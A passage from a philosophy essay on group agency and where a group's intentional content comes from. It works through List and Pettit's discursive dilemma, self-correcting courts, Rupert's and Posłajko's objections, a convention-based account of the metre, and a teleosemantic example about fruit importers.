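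They consider a group of at least two people who judge several connected propositions, including *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*". In the contract case, *p* could be that there was a valid contract, *q* that the defendant's behaviour would breach such a contract, and "*p* and *q*" that he is liable. A rule takes everyone's judgements and produces a set of judgements for the group. That set should be complete, which means that for each proposition the group accepts either it or its negation. It should be consistent, so that the group never accepts both. And it should be deductively closed, so that the group also accepts any of the propositions that follow from those it accepts. List and Pettit assume that each member's own judgements already meet these standards. They then place three conditions on the rule:

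- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgements that such members could hold.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which judgements, so the result would be the same if two members swapped all of theirs.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

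The theorem states that no rule can meet all three conditions and always give the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements. For three judges, the proof needs only the pattern of votes in the contract case:

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | not (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
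| Number who accept | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Universal domain requires the rule to produce a result for these votes. Anonymity and systematicity prevent it from taking account of who accepts a proposition or which proposition it is, so its result for each proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q* and two accept "not (*p* and *q*)", so the rule must accept all three propositions or reject all three.

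Suppose the group accepts them. It must then also accept "*p* and *q*", which follows from *p* together with *q* and contradicts "not (*p* and *q*)". Now suppose the group rejects them. Since it has rejected "not (*p* and *q*)", it must accept "*p* and *q*" to be complete. But *p* follows from "*p* and *q*", so it must also accept *p*, which it has rejected. Either way the group contradicts itself, so there is no such rule.

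The proof extends to any larger odd number of judges. We add the extra judges in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who rejects both, so each pair adds one vote to each of the three propositions. With an even number, we have half the judges accept "*p* and *q*" and half reject it. The rule must then treat that proposition and its negation alike, so the group accepts both or neither.

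The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two thirds of the votes, and even to one that always adopts the minority view. Systematicity seems the easiest condition to give up, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. The law defines guilt in terms of cause, intent and malice, so a court has a good reason to treat the question of guilt differently from the others.

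### What a court can give up

A court doesn't need universal domain if its judges think sufficiently alike. Suppose the judges can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. If their number is odd, the judge in the middle is always in the majority, and the court's judgements are as consistent as hers. The judges in the murder case can't form such a line, because the one in the middle would have to accept all three elements, and no judge does.

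A court can give up anonymity by letting the presiding judge decide. List and Pettit think company directors often have this kind of power, though shareholders can revolt. The group's judgements are then coherent because the judgements of one person, or a few people, are coherent. But a group run by a dictator is unlikely to have a mind of its own.

A group can also give up completeness. List and Pettit report that a group stays consistent if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support, where *k* is the number of propositions. The murder case has four propositions, so each needs more than three quarters of the votes, and a court of three would have to be unanimous. The court would hold that the defendant was not guilty and have no view about cause, intent or malice.

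The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the court votes only on the elements and derives the verdict from the results. In a more general, sequential procedure, the group takes the propositions in a fixed order and votes on each one unless its earlier decisions have already settled it. The order can matter a great deal. If the court first rejects guilt unanimously, and then finds that the defendant caused the death and did so intentionally, it has to hold that there was no malice, although two of the three judges think there was. If it had left the question of cause until last, it would have had to hold that he didn't cause the death.

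List and Pettit point out that no proposition is a premise by nature, and that people disagree about which ones to treat as premises. So what the court holds depends partly on who chose the order in which it considers the propositions.

The court could instead vote only on guilt, but then it would have no reason for its verdict. Moen notes in *Redundant Group Agency* that a group starting from the conclusion may have to give up one of its premises with no way to decide which. This makes the premise-based procedure more useful to defenders of group agency, since we expect an agent to be able to give reasons for what it does.

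### Three conditions for agency

A court needs more than a consistent set of judgements to be an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for agency, taken from his 2011 book with Pettit. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings based on both. If I believe that there is tea in the kitchen, want some and go to get it, I meet all three conditions.

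A court arguably meets them too, since it holds that the defendant is guilty, aims to apply the law and sends him to prison. But it is a fairly weak example of agency, because it mostly waits for others to bring it questions. A company that notices a shortage, looks for a new supplier and haggles over the price is a better one.

List's main argument for group agency is that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, as economists do when they assume that a firm maximises its profits. If we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, he thinks, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has that property. This argument doesn't rely on the theorem, but the theorem helps by showing why we can't always replace the group's view on each question with the view that most of its members take.

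None of these conditions requires an agent's content to come from a particular source. List applies them to robots as well as companies, although there is no matching theorem for AI systems. Someone who thinks agents need content of their own can agree that a court meets all three conditions and still deny that it is an agent. List's account is therefore an alternative to step 1 of the objection, but it doesn't show that step 1 is false.

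### Disagreeing with the judges and meaning something by it

A group can disagree with its members without having original intentionality. In the murder case, the court holds that the defendant is guilty and none of the judges does, so the court can't have borrowed its view from them. But the content of that view is independent only if the verdict would mean the same whatever the judges, or anyone else, took it to mean.

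If I type 4,871 × 3,962 into a calculator, it displays 19,298,902. Quite possibly no one has ever had a belief about that product, but the display is about a number only because people use numerals in a certain way. The premise-based court is similar in this respect. Anyone who knew the rule and the judges' nine votes on the elements could work out the verdict by hand.

The theorem can't close this gap, because its proof doesn't depend on what *p* and *q* mean. The proof works equally well whether they concern contracts, electric shocks or the weather, so the theorem can't explain what gives them the meaning they have.

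We can also apply the test of constitutive dependence. If everyone in the legal system began to use "malice" to mean mere carelessness, the same votes on the same forms would convict people of something else. As with Island Ferries, the test is less clear-cut because the judges are parts of the court, but nothing in the voting procedure would preserve the old meaning.

O'Madagain thinks "guilty", in the court's judgment, can't get its meaning just from the judges all happening to mean the same thing by it. On most accounts of group belief, each judge endorses the verdict on the court's behalf partly because the others do, so they have to know that they are all endorsing the same thing. That requirement is reasonable, but it concerns what the judges know and leaves open whether a group could get its concepts from another source.

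A group attitude that diverges from the members' attitudes may still depend only on them. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, points out that List and Pettit themselves accept that members' attitudes completely determine a group's attitudes. This is compatible with the murder case, because the judges' votes on the elements, together with their commitment to the procedure, could determine a verdict that none of them believes.

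Epstein thinks the thesis is false, but he rejects two arguments against it. The first starts from the claim that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. Even if it does, a group could get all its content through its members' thoughts. The second is that outsiders decide who the members are, as the President and the Senate do for the US Supreme Court. But once we know who the judges are, their attitudes might still settle the court's.

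Epstein finds it more plausible that the thesis fails for what he calls hybrids, which include equipment as well as people. A scientific community that relies on automatic weather stations may know things that no scientist's state of mind determines. This isn't strictly an argument about groups, which consist only of people, but it bears on companies because Epstein thinks corporations are better understood as hybrids. He doubts a related argument, that a notebook could contain part of a group's belief as it might contain part of a forgetful person's, because it is hard to say where even one person's belief is located, and harder still for a group's.

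Epstein argued earlier that a group's actions depend partly on outsiders and on its material circumstances. Since a group's attitudes must match its actions to perform their function, he concluded that the attitudes depend on those things too. He admits that this argument is indirect and that a critic could deny that a group's attitudes and actions fit together so closely. His new, simpler argument uses an example in which George remembers that there is something called "the categorical something-or-other", and Martha remembers "the something-or-other imperative". Together they have a thought about the categorical imperative, a principle in Kant's ethics, though neither has that thought alone.

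If this is right, a pair can have content that neither member has. But the pair doesn't understand the categorical imperative any better than George or Martha does. Their joint thought is about it because they defer to people who know some Kant. This is a counterexample to the thesis about members, but it doesn't give the pair original intentionality, because the content comes from the experts' minds.

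Epstein also suggests that several people might pick out a thing by pointing at it together, so that the group has an attitude towards it that its members lack. That would be a better model for original content, since the thing itself, rather than an expert, would help to determine what the attitude was about. But he acknowledges that the members would probably acquire the same content by taking part, and that his cases aren't yet worked out well enough to be conclusive.

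### A group that corrects itself

The best reply to the comparison with a calculator is that some groups respond to their own mistakes, which a calculator doesn't do. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes against cuts, and the party also wants to balance the budget, its commitments conflict. It then has to give up at least one of them, even if no member has ever held all of these views.

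Moen describes a procedure that Pettit favours for such cases. The members vote, look at all the results together and, if they are inconsistent, discuss what to change. Deborah Tollefsen adds that in doing this the members reason from the organisation's point of view, not their own.

A court could work in a similar way. Suppose that, after the murder conviction, the same three judges try a woman for helping the killer. They have to treat it as settled that he acted with malice, although Judge A still doesn't believe it. If new evidence then shows that he was in another country at the time, the court has to reopen his case and reconsider hers. The earlier verdict guides the court's later decisions, has consequences for other questions and can be revised in light of new evidence. In these respects the court is more like Dennett's survival robot than his coin tester.

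One can object that the judges do all this correcting, and can do it only because they already know what "malice" means. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a related puzzle about Pettit's theory that a set of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group. It is hard to see how they could do this as a group unless they were already an agent.

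The obvious solution is for each judge first to agree to be bound by the procedure, with the court's own reasoning beginning afterwards. This seems to me a correct account of how that reasoning might start, but it means that the court's first commitments get their content from the judges.

That needn't be permanent. A court might take its words from its first judges, just as the student learned the word "inflation" from a textbook. Over a century of correcting its own rulings, it might then develop a use of "malice" that none of those judges would have recognised.

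This reply doesn't need the discursive dilemma. A court could correct itself even if its judges agreed with all its rulings, and a court that regularly reached verdicts no judge accepted might never review them. So if original content depends on self-correction, the murder case is irrelevant to whether a court has it. The case is useful because it shows that we can't always identify the court's view with what its judges think about the same question.

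### Judges who vote against their own findings

A group can correct itself only through its members, who may care more about the outcome than about the truth of each premise. Moen argues that this undermines the case for group agency. In the murder trial, for example, Judge A believes the defendant intended to kill, but she can see that the court is about to convict a man she thinks is not guilty. If she votes against intent, only Judge C still supports it, and the defendant goes free. Judges B and C have the same motive. If all three vote no on everything, the court finds unanimously that the defendant didn't cause the death, although two of its judges believe he did. No single judge could then change the verdict by going back to honest votes.

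So the verdicts that look most like a group's own, because no member accepts them, are also the ones members have most reason to prevent.

Moen's own example is a political party whose members all believe, on overwhelming evidence, that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two thirds of them don't think it follows that the party should support cutting emissions. To make sure it won't, they also vote against the claim about warming, so the party denies something that every member believes. Honest votes would already have defeated the policy, but Moen explains the lie as a precaution in case other members change their minds or are lying themselves.

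This matters because List, Pettit and Tollefsen largely rely on Dennett's intentional stance, from which we expect an agent to believe what the evidence clearly supports. Moen argues that we can make sense of the party's denial only by looking at its individual members, and that once we do, we no longer need to treat the party as an agent.

List and Pettit acknowledge the problem and show that members have no incentive to misreport their views if the rule decides each proposition separately and extra support for a proposition can never cause the group to reject it. But these conditions are hard to meet when the propositions are logically connected, as they are in every case of the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit therefore also suggest encouraging members to care more about the reasons for a decision and less about the outcome. Moen replies that this makes group agency depend on an ideal,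 whereas Dennett's method is supposed to apply to things as they are.

Moen is right that a theory of group agency can't assume honest voters, but his example is less damaging than he thinks. An observer who knew only that the party opposed climate policy might well predict that it would deny the science. We explain individuals the same way. Moen himself imagines Linda, who rejects the evidence about warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does now. He answers that Linda has no smaller agents inside her misreporting their beliefs. The two errors do come about differently, but that doesn't make the party's error any harder to predict than hers.

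He also discusses a group that divides its questions between experts, but sets the case aside as rare. Suppose a roads agency lets its geologists decide whether a hillside is waterlogged and its engineers decide whether a waterlogged hillside would make the road below unsafe. The geologists say the hillside is waterlogged but doubt that this makes the road unsafe. The engineers say a waterlogged hillside would make the road unsafe but doubt that this one is waterlogged. Everyone thinks the road is safe, but the agency combines the two teams' answers and closes it. Moen treats the members' unanimous view as a sign of what a rational group would believe. But if each team is reliable only about its own question, the agency has better grounds for closing the road than anyone has for keeping it open. Treating the agency as an agent that acts on the best available evidence explains the closure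 quite well.

None of this settles where the content of a group's judgements comes from. When Moen says that the party's judgement about warming is false, he takes for granted that it has content, since a judgement without content couldn't be false. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is real or a fiction. If it is a fiction, the court in the murder case has at most an as-if belief that the defendant is guilty. The written judgment would still have the ordinary derived content that he is guilty, and the prison would still act on it.

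## Theories of content applied to a parliament and a standards bureau

If the court's verdict didn't get its meaning from the judges' understanding of "malice", it would have to get it from something else. Philosophers have several theories of how a physical thing can be about something without anyone interpreting it. They designed these theories for people and animals, but one can also apply them to a committee. If one of them fits, a group could have content that doesn't come from its members.

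### Groups and perception

Causal and informational theories start from the fact that some states vary reliably with conditions in the world. In the simplest version, a state represents whatever causes it, but then it could never be mistaken, as the example of the coin tester and the slugs showed. More careful versions try to allow for error. Jerry Fodor's solution uses the example of a person who sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "cow". Horses cause that thought only because cows do, whereas cows would still cause it even if horses never did. So the thought means cow, and she has mistaken the horse for one. Other theories base content on whatever first gave rise to a concept, or on a structural match between the representation and the thing, as between a map and a coastline. Teleosemantics bases it on what the mechanism was selected to do, as in the frog example.

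O'Madagain discusses an objection to group concepts from Robert Rupert's *Minding One's Cognitive Systems* (2005). Rupert argues that our best theories of content all rely on mechanisms such as perception. A person's concept of a dog, for example, connects with dogs partly through states of seeing and hearing them. The members of a group can see dogs, but the group itself has no perceptual states. So these theories give us no reason to think that groups have concepts, and it is hard to see how anything could have beliefs without concepts.

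The objection is weaker against some of these theories than others. Suppose a shop's stock file lists twelve jars of honey. The figure falls when a jar is sold and rises after a delivery, so it carries information about the shelves. On a theory that requires only reliable dependence, it doesn't matter whether a stocktaker's eyes or a scanner at the till provides the connection. But a stocktaker writes "12" because she believes there are twelve jars, and the numeral means twelve because people use it that way. A scanner removes the dependence on her belief but not on how people use the numeral. If software orders more honey whenever the figure drops below five, though, the figure can affect what the shop does without anyone reading it.

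### Does Microsoft's intention explain anything?

Rupert's second argument in *Against Group Cognitive States* doesn't depend on perception. Its premise is that if groups have mental states, those states must help to explain something. It seems true that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, and this might explain why a woman called Sally receives a job offer, a key to an office and money from the company's account. But the people on the hiring committee voted to employ her, and somebody posted the letter. Once we know what these people thought and did, Rupert argues, an intention belonging to Microsoft explains nothing more. The sentence about Microsoft may still be true, just as it is true that the average American family has 3.14 members although no actual family does.

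One objection is that neurons would make a person's intentions redundant in the same way. Rupert replies that we each have independent evidence, from our own case, that people have mental states. He also distinguishes between explanations from different sciences and explanations from the same one. Psychology finds patterns in behaviour that a description of neurons would miss, so we need it as well as neuroscience. But the committee's intentions and Microsoft's supposed intention both belong to psychology, and a theorist who already accepts the first shouldn't add the second without need.

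He applies this to flocks of birds. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the birds will go to the first site. A single great tit already divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found there. A hundred of them will therefore spread out efficiently, as if the flock had solved a problem, without the flock representing anything.

Rupert can easily explain the flock of birds, because each bird does on a small scale what the flock does on a large one. The insurer that raised its premiums in a flood-prone valley is harder to explain, since none of its employees had realised that floods were becoming more common. Rupert can include the claim forms and the pricing formula, because he allows for the physical things that people use and pass on. That would completely explain the higher premiums, but perhaps not why the insurer would also have raised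 them with different staff and forms. Rupert thinks that explaining a pattern doesn't require a new kind of state if the pattern comes from straightforwardly combining individuals' states. It is debatable whether the insurer combines them straightforwardly, and Rupert leaves open that future research could show that group states do explain something.

### One kind of belief or two

Even if a firm's states explain what it does, they may not be beliefs in the sense that people's are. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, compares "belief" to "jade", a single word for two different minerals. Groups don't do many of the things people do, such as posting dating profiles or putting their children down for naps. So he thinks it wouldn't be surprising if the states that produce court rulings were different in kind from those that produce human behavior, however useful the group states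 are to social scientists.

Rupert challenges List's argument that we should believe in group agents because social science needs them. List is a functionalist, so he defines a belief by its place in a network of states. In a person, that network includes hope, fear, perception, memory and dreaming, but an economist's model of a firm contains only a small fragment of it. List therefore needs a definition of belief that is detailed enough to help explain human behaviour but loose enough for firms to satisfy, and Rupert doubts that List has one.

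Rupert proposes a test he calls "tweak-and-extend". Physicists can start with an equation for an idealised pendulum, add a term for friction, then another for an outside force. The resulting family of equations describes many different systems, which is strong evidence that they are all harmonic oscillators. Similarly, if researchers could turn a successful model of human thinking into a successful model of a firm through a series of small adjustments, that would be evidence that people and firms both think. The parts the two models share would also have to contribute to the explanations. Rupert considers whether groups might have a different kind of cognition from ours, but he ends up pessimistic.

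Lima (2023), in *Comments on Poslajko's "Group Minds and the Metaphysics of Belief"*, suggests two replies to the related complaint that generalisations about people's beliefs don't hold for groups. One is to revise the concept of belief. Philosophers had good reason to think that some animals perceive, so they changed a definition of perception that had excluded those animals. The other is to recognise a separate state, a "we-belief", similar enough to individual belief to share its name.

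Either reply might successfully defend the claim that groups have beliefs, but where a group's content comes from is a separate question. If firms failed Rupert's test, their records wouldn't be beliefs of the human kind, but that wouldn't show that the content of those records came from people. A frog's visual signal isn't much like a human belief either, and its content doesn't come from people.

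### How a committee could fix a meaning

O'Madagain answers the argument about perception by denying that concepts require it. On one type of theory, the inferences a concept allows make it the concept it is. On another, concepts are abstract objects, which could exist even if nobody ever thought of anything. Perception is part of neither theory, and neither is contradictory. He argues that on all theories of concepts, concepts determine what the beliefs containing them are about. So a group has concepts if facts about the group as such determine the meanings of the sentences it uses to state its views.

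That is a good answer to anyone who thinks group concepts are impossible by definition. It is less effective against Rupert, who appeals to the theories he considers best. To answer him fully, O'Madagain would have to show that one of the other theories both makes sense and is true.

To explain how a group could determine a meaning, O'Madagain turns to David Lewis's 1969 account of convention. A regularity in a group's behaviour, such as driving on the left, is a convention if:

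1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do.
4. All of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Lewis applied his account of convention to language. In a group that speaks English, people say "the road is closed" only if the road is closed, and believe that it is closed when someone else says so. They do this because they expect the same truthfulness and trust from one another. This convention gives the sentence its meaning.

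The theory that meaning depends on convention has well-known problems as a general theory of language. Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, calls a guest "the very pineapple of politeness", and her listeners understand her although no convention gives "pineapple" that meaning. A language also has infinitely many sentences, but speakers have evidence of how others use only a finite number of them. O'Madagain thinks neither problem prevents the theory from applying to a committee. Its members couldn't commit together to one of Mrs Malaprop's sentences because, like the judges, they have to know that they are all endorsing the same thing. And they need conventions only for the sentences they vote on.

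### The vote on the metre

His main example is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which was founded in 1875 and has since refined the definition of the metre several times. Manufacturers who exchange parts across borders need precise measurements, as do surveyors who combine results from different countries. When the bureau considers a new standard, it asks whether the standard is close enough to the old one to keep earlier records usable, whether it is more precise, and whether people around the world can reproduce it. In 1983 it defined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, partly because widely available equipment could already measure that distance.

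O'Madagain reports that the votes on the metre have always been unanimous, but that the rules require only an absolute majority (more than half of everyone entitled to vote). He imagines three equal blocs of voters, each thinking that a proposed standard fails a different one of the three requirements. On each requirement, a two-thirds majority therefore votes that the standard passes. If the bureau has committed itself to whatever follows from its votes on the requirements, it must adopt a definition that every voter considers inadequate, just as the court had to convict.

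However, the absolute-majority rule wouldn't produce this result on its own. If the bureau voted directly on the new definition, all three blocs would vote it down. O'Madagain has to add the commitment to accept what follows from separate votes, and he presents that as something a group could adopt rather than as the bureau's actual practice. The rule alone allows a more ordinary result, in which a definition passes although nearly half the voters oppose it.

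The example also bears on how people borrow meanings from experts. O'Madagain imagines two physicists who disagree about whether a metre is longer or shorter than 1/300,000,000 of the distance light travels in a second. (It is slightly longer.) If each had a private meaning for "metre", they could both be right and wouldn't be disagreeing. So they presumably mean whatever the bureau means. O'Madagain argues that their deference to the bureau ends in a vote, and the result of a vote need not match any voter's opinion. Philosophers who accept such deference often assume instead that it ends in the mind of some individual. Fodor, for example, thought that his concept of an elm could depend on a botanist's because the botanist's didn't depend on anyone else's.

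### Is the meaning the bureau's own?

In the imagined vote, every voter thinks the new definition is a bad choice, but once the chairman announces the result, they all know which distance "metre" now stands for. They disagree with the bureau only about whether the word should mean that. The court's judges, by contrast, reject the verdict itself. So the vote shows that a group can choose a meaning that none of its members would have chosen. That is not enough to show, as O'Madagain needs to, that the meaning is independent of their minds.

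Lewis's account makes the constitutive dependence explicit, because his conditions are about what individuals do, expect, prefer and know. If everyone stopped expecting others to use "metre" for that distance, the word would lose its meaning, even if the bureau's resolution was still in its files. The definition also contains the words "light", "vacuum" and "second", which the voters understood before they met. O'Madagain is right that no single mind settles what a metre is, but the French sentence about thirst doesn't depend on any single mind either, and its content is still derived.

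One might reply that the world helps to fix the meaning too. After 1983, the length of a metre depended on how far light travels in a fixed fraction of a second, and everyone at the bureau could be wrong about whether a particular steel bar was a metre long. If surroundings help to determine what individuals think about, Epstein asks, why should a group's surroundings matter only through its members? He compares a group's attitudes to an art collection to show that a whole can depend on something that none of its parts depends on. Matisse's work is part of what makes *Le Bonheur de Vivre* the painting it is, and Albert Barnes had nothing to do with that. But the Barnes Collection, which includes the painting, wouldn't exist if Barnes hadn't assembled it.

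Epstein's comparison makes it reasonable to look for group content of this kind, but the metre isn't a good example. The speed of light matters to the bureau's concept only because the voters understood and officially adopted a definition that mentions light.

### What Congress meant

Parliaments are a harder test, because courts often hold that a parliament meant something other than the literal meaning of its words. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (Poslajko 2025) uses a simplified version of *United Steelworkers v. Weber* as an example. The US Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination "against any individual because of his race", and the Supreme Court had to decide whether private companies broke this law by voluntarily running affirmative action programmes. Read literally, the Act seems to prohibit favouring people of any race. The Court held that the programmes were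 legal, because Congress had intended the Act to help non-white Americans.

The text of the Act has derived content, as any English sentence does. The court relied on further content that was supposed to belong to Congress. According to *The normative construction of legislative intent*, lawyers care whether such content exists because, if a legislature can't have intentions, its laws don't get their meaning from it and can be legitimate only by having gone through the correct procedure. This would be a serious problem for democratic theory, but it isn't evidence that legislatures do have intentions.

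Richard Ekins offers a comparatively modest account of legislative intent. As Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* describes it, the legislators jointly intend the proposal in front of them, and all of them, including those who lose the vote, intend the result to be binding. Their personal intentions about a particular law don't affect its content. This explains how a divided parliament can act together. But the proposal means what it does because people drafted it in a language the members understand, so its content is derived. The account also doesn't settle *Weber*, where the parties could still disagree about whether the proposal was to ban all racial preferences or to improve the position of non-white workers.

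Poslajko argues against a much more ambitious view, which he builds from two existing ones. The first is that legal interpretation aims to discover what the legislature actually intended. The second is that some organised groups have intentional states that can't be reduced to their members' states. Stephanie Collins and David Tan had already combined the two in a theory on which a parliament has its own point of view, and judges try to find out what a law means from that point of view. Poslajko strengthens this combination into what he calls Strong Realism, the view that a parliament has irreducible intentions, defined by their functional role, and that these intentions objectively determine the content of its laws.

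He deliberately chooses such a strong version because, if he attacked a weaker one, realists could say he had ignored their best theory. He argues that Strong Realism fails and that any weaker version gives up something that made realism attractive.

In *Legislative intentions and the (hard) problem of content*, the abstract of a talk, Posłajko (2024) argues that legislatures aren't complex enough to have propositional states of their own. He reasons that nothing requires a parliament to have even a minimal degree of internal complexity, so we can't regard it as able to produce intentions with determinate content.

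Block's Coke machine shows why complexity might matter. After receiving a nickel, the machine is in state S2. We could interpret S2 as a belief that someone has paid five cents, a belief that five cents are still owed, or a desire for another coin. The machine has only two states and a few rules, so nothing in it favours one interpretation over the others. A person's belief that she has paid five cents affects what she says, remembers and complains about, which rules out many other interpretations. A body that only counts votes is more like the machine than the person.

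Parliaments needn't be complex, but some are. The US Congress has committees, legal staff and extensive written records, so a defender of Strong Realism could say that it has intentions of its own even if a simpler parliament doesn't. But suppose an island's assembly has nine members and no staff, meets twice a year and votes by show of hands. Its fishing laws can be as valid and precise as an Act of Congress. If a law got its content from the legislature's irreducible intentions, the island's laws would have no content. So Posłajko seems right that such intentions can't be what gives laws in general their content, although this doesn't prove that Congress has no intentions.

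Even a complex legislature does little with its laws after passing them, because police, officials and courts apply them. Congress can amend an Act that it thinks a court has misread, but it may do so years later and with different members. It might have behaved the same way until *Weber* came up whether it had intended to ban all racial preferences or to help non-white workers. Island Ferries was different, because its offices kept acting on their target and tried something new when the discount failed. Rupert's account of cognition includes a related requirement, that a cognitive system consist of lasting mechanisms that work together, in overlapping combinations, to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. A voting procedure does not meet this requirement because it produces only one kind.

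Posłajko thinks this leaves two options for those who want to interpret laws by intention. They can appeal to intentions that the members share, or they can say that a parliament's intentions are whatever the best interpretation of its conduct ascribes to it. He thinks neither gives them everything they want. The first makes the content depend on the members, who may share very little in a divided parliament. The second makes it depend partly on interpreters, so a judge who claims to discover what Congress intended is helping to create it. Posłajko prefers to treat legislative intent as a construction or a fiction. If it is a fiction, Congress's intention to help non-white Americans has only as-if content.

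### Firms that survive

A trading firm usually acts on its own records every day, and it can go bankrupt if they are wrong. If teleosemantics is right, competition might therefore give content to a firm's routines much as natural selection gives content to a frog's visual signals. The case for parliaments is weaker, because there are few of them and a bad law rarely ends one.

Suppose some fruit importers mark a shipment "hold" if its papers arrive more than two days after the ship. They started this so the accounts office could catch up. Under an old insurance rule, warehouse staff open any crate that has been standing for a day, and the firm doesn't pay for any rotten fruit they find. As it happens, exporters with rotten fruit tend to send their papers late. Importers who use the "hold" mark therefore lose less money, and those who don't are more likely to fail. When employees leave to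 start their own firms, they copy their old firm's office procedures without thinking. After thirty years, most importers in the port use the mark. Nobody has noticed that the held fruit is worse, because nobody opens the other crates.

The staff will say the mark means that accounts needs more time. But firms have the routine now because it helped earlier firms avoid paying for rotten fruit. On a theory like Millikan's, the mark therefore also means that the fruit is rotten, and a "hold" on good fruit is a mistake even if the papers were late. Nobody assigned this content, and it also passes the test of constitutive dependence. If the staff came to believe that they were holding the crates out of respect for the firm's founder, but kept treating them the same way, the mark would still mean that the fruit was rotten. The two-bitser's state Q, by contrast, changed its meaning when its owners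 wanted different coins.

This works only if the routine spreads because new firms copy it from successful old ones. Survival alone isn't enough. Hard pebbles last longer on a beach than soft ones, but their hardness doesn't represent anything. If the new firms' founders copied the routine because they understood that it kept out rotten fruit, the content could come from the founders. Firms also survive for other reasons, such as cheap loans or a good location, so a useless routine can spread because a lucky firm had it. Only a detailed history of the trade could show that the "hold" mark spread because of what it detected.

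Exactly what the mark would mean is also uncertain. It might represent rotten fruit, a dishonest exporter or a likely loss, and the history may not settle which. The same problem arises with frogs, which might be representing flies or just small dark things, so it is no worse for firms than for animals.

Rupert could accept the whole story and deny that the mark is a cognitive state. He says in *Against Group Cognitive States* that he isn't trying to show that groups lack causally important non-cognitive states. The mark is certainly much less than a belief. The firm can't combine it with other information to conclude that a particular exporter is unreliable, or wonder whether it is true. Poslajko's point about complexity applies here as much as to parliaments. But the example does challenge the claim in step 3 that a company's states have at most derived content. If teleosemantics is true,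 a company could have a state with original content without being anything like an agent.

The content might not stay independent of the staff for long. Suppose a manager opens some of the other crates, realises that the "hold" mark has been picking out rotten fruit and explains this in the office manual. Clerks then use the mark because they believe this. If the exporters later changed their habits, so that late papers went with the best fruit, the staff could rewrite the manual in an afternoon, long before any firm failed.

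## A community of speakers as the first source of meaning

Once the clerks understood what the "hold" mark picked out, it was easier to trace its content to them. But tracing a company's content to its staff supports the objection only if the staff didn't borrow their content too. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the usual view with the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", which is about Napoleon because the people who use it have beliefs about him. Other philosophers hold that people can have such beliefs only because they belong to a community of speakers. On this view, people get their content from others, just as a company does.

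Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, challenges an "individualist orthodoxy" which holds that facts about public languages derive from people's mental states, and that those states are largely independent of such facts. Grice's proposal that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions is an example of this orthodoxy.

### Haugeland's three bases

In *The Intentionality All-Stars* (1990), which Veit describes in detail, Haugeland assigned theories of intentionality to positions on a baseball field. At first base are the neo-Cartesians, such as Jerry Fodor, who look for original intentionality in states inside an individual. They have to explain how such a state differs from a printed word. Haugeland answers on their behalf that printed words do nothing by themselves, whereas thoughts interact in ways that suit their meanings. For example, a belief that it is raining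 and a desire to stay dry can produce a decision to take an umbrella.

The neo-behaviourists at second base, who include W. V. Quine and Dennett, start from a system's overall behaviour and ask whether an interpreter can usefully explain it by ascribing beliefs and desires to the system. Haugeland worries that this test is too generous, because one could say that a mousetrap wants to kill a mouse, believes that snapping will kill it and believes that a mouse is within reach.

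Neo-pragmatists, among them Martin Heidegger, Wilfrid Sellars, Robert Brandom and Haugeland, think original intentionality is a social institution that a community maintains by making its members conform to shared norms. This view is too narrow, because it seems to exclude animals, solitary robots and people who grow up alone.

Veit says that neo-behaviourists deny that there is any original intentionality. Dennett does deny it, but other neo-behaviourists needn't. Haugeland presents the positions at all three bases, including neo-behaviourism, as accounts of the "larger pattern" that makes original intentionality possible. A neo-behaviourist could therefore say that a system has original intentionality whenever its behaviour shows the right pattern.

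Haugeland puts some philosophers in the outfield because they have no such account. Searle stands behind first base because he is sure that brain states have intentionality but leaves it to biology to explain how. B. F. Skinner, who holds that science can explain behaviour without mentioning intentionality, is far behind second. Richard Rorty and Jacques Derrida are behind third because they regard intentionality as only a way of talking, which we are no more obliged to adopt than talk of goblins.

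### What makes a piece of wood a rook

The neo-pragmatists' favourite example is chess. If a set has lost a rook, a bottle top can replace it. Whatever its shape or material, the bottle top is a rook because the players let it move along ranks and files and object if someone moves it diagonally.

Haugeland (2013), in *remissão referencial*, an excerpt on a Portuguese website, imagines that nobody has written down the rules of chess and that people follow them only as "how one acts" at a chessboard. These people, whom he calls conformists, imitate one another and put pressure on anyone who acts differently. The pressure is important because imitation alone would produce only a habit, and breaking a habit is just unusual. By correcting someone who acts differently, the others treat what she did as wrong.

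Haugeland also points out that chess norms can't exist one at a time. The norms about check, castling and moving one square all involve the same king, along with squares, threats and other pieces. He calls anything that figures in many connected norms a role. A community couldn't have kings without any other part of the game.

Searle could accept nearly all of this, since a rook has a status function just as a banknote does. But he thinks the people who accept that the bottle top is a rook already have intrinsic intentionality, whereas the neo-pragmatists want to use shared norms to explain how people come to have contentful thoughts at all.

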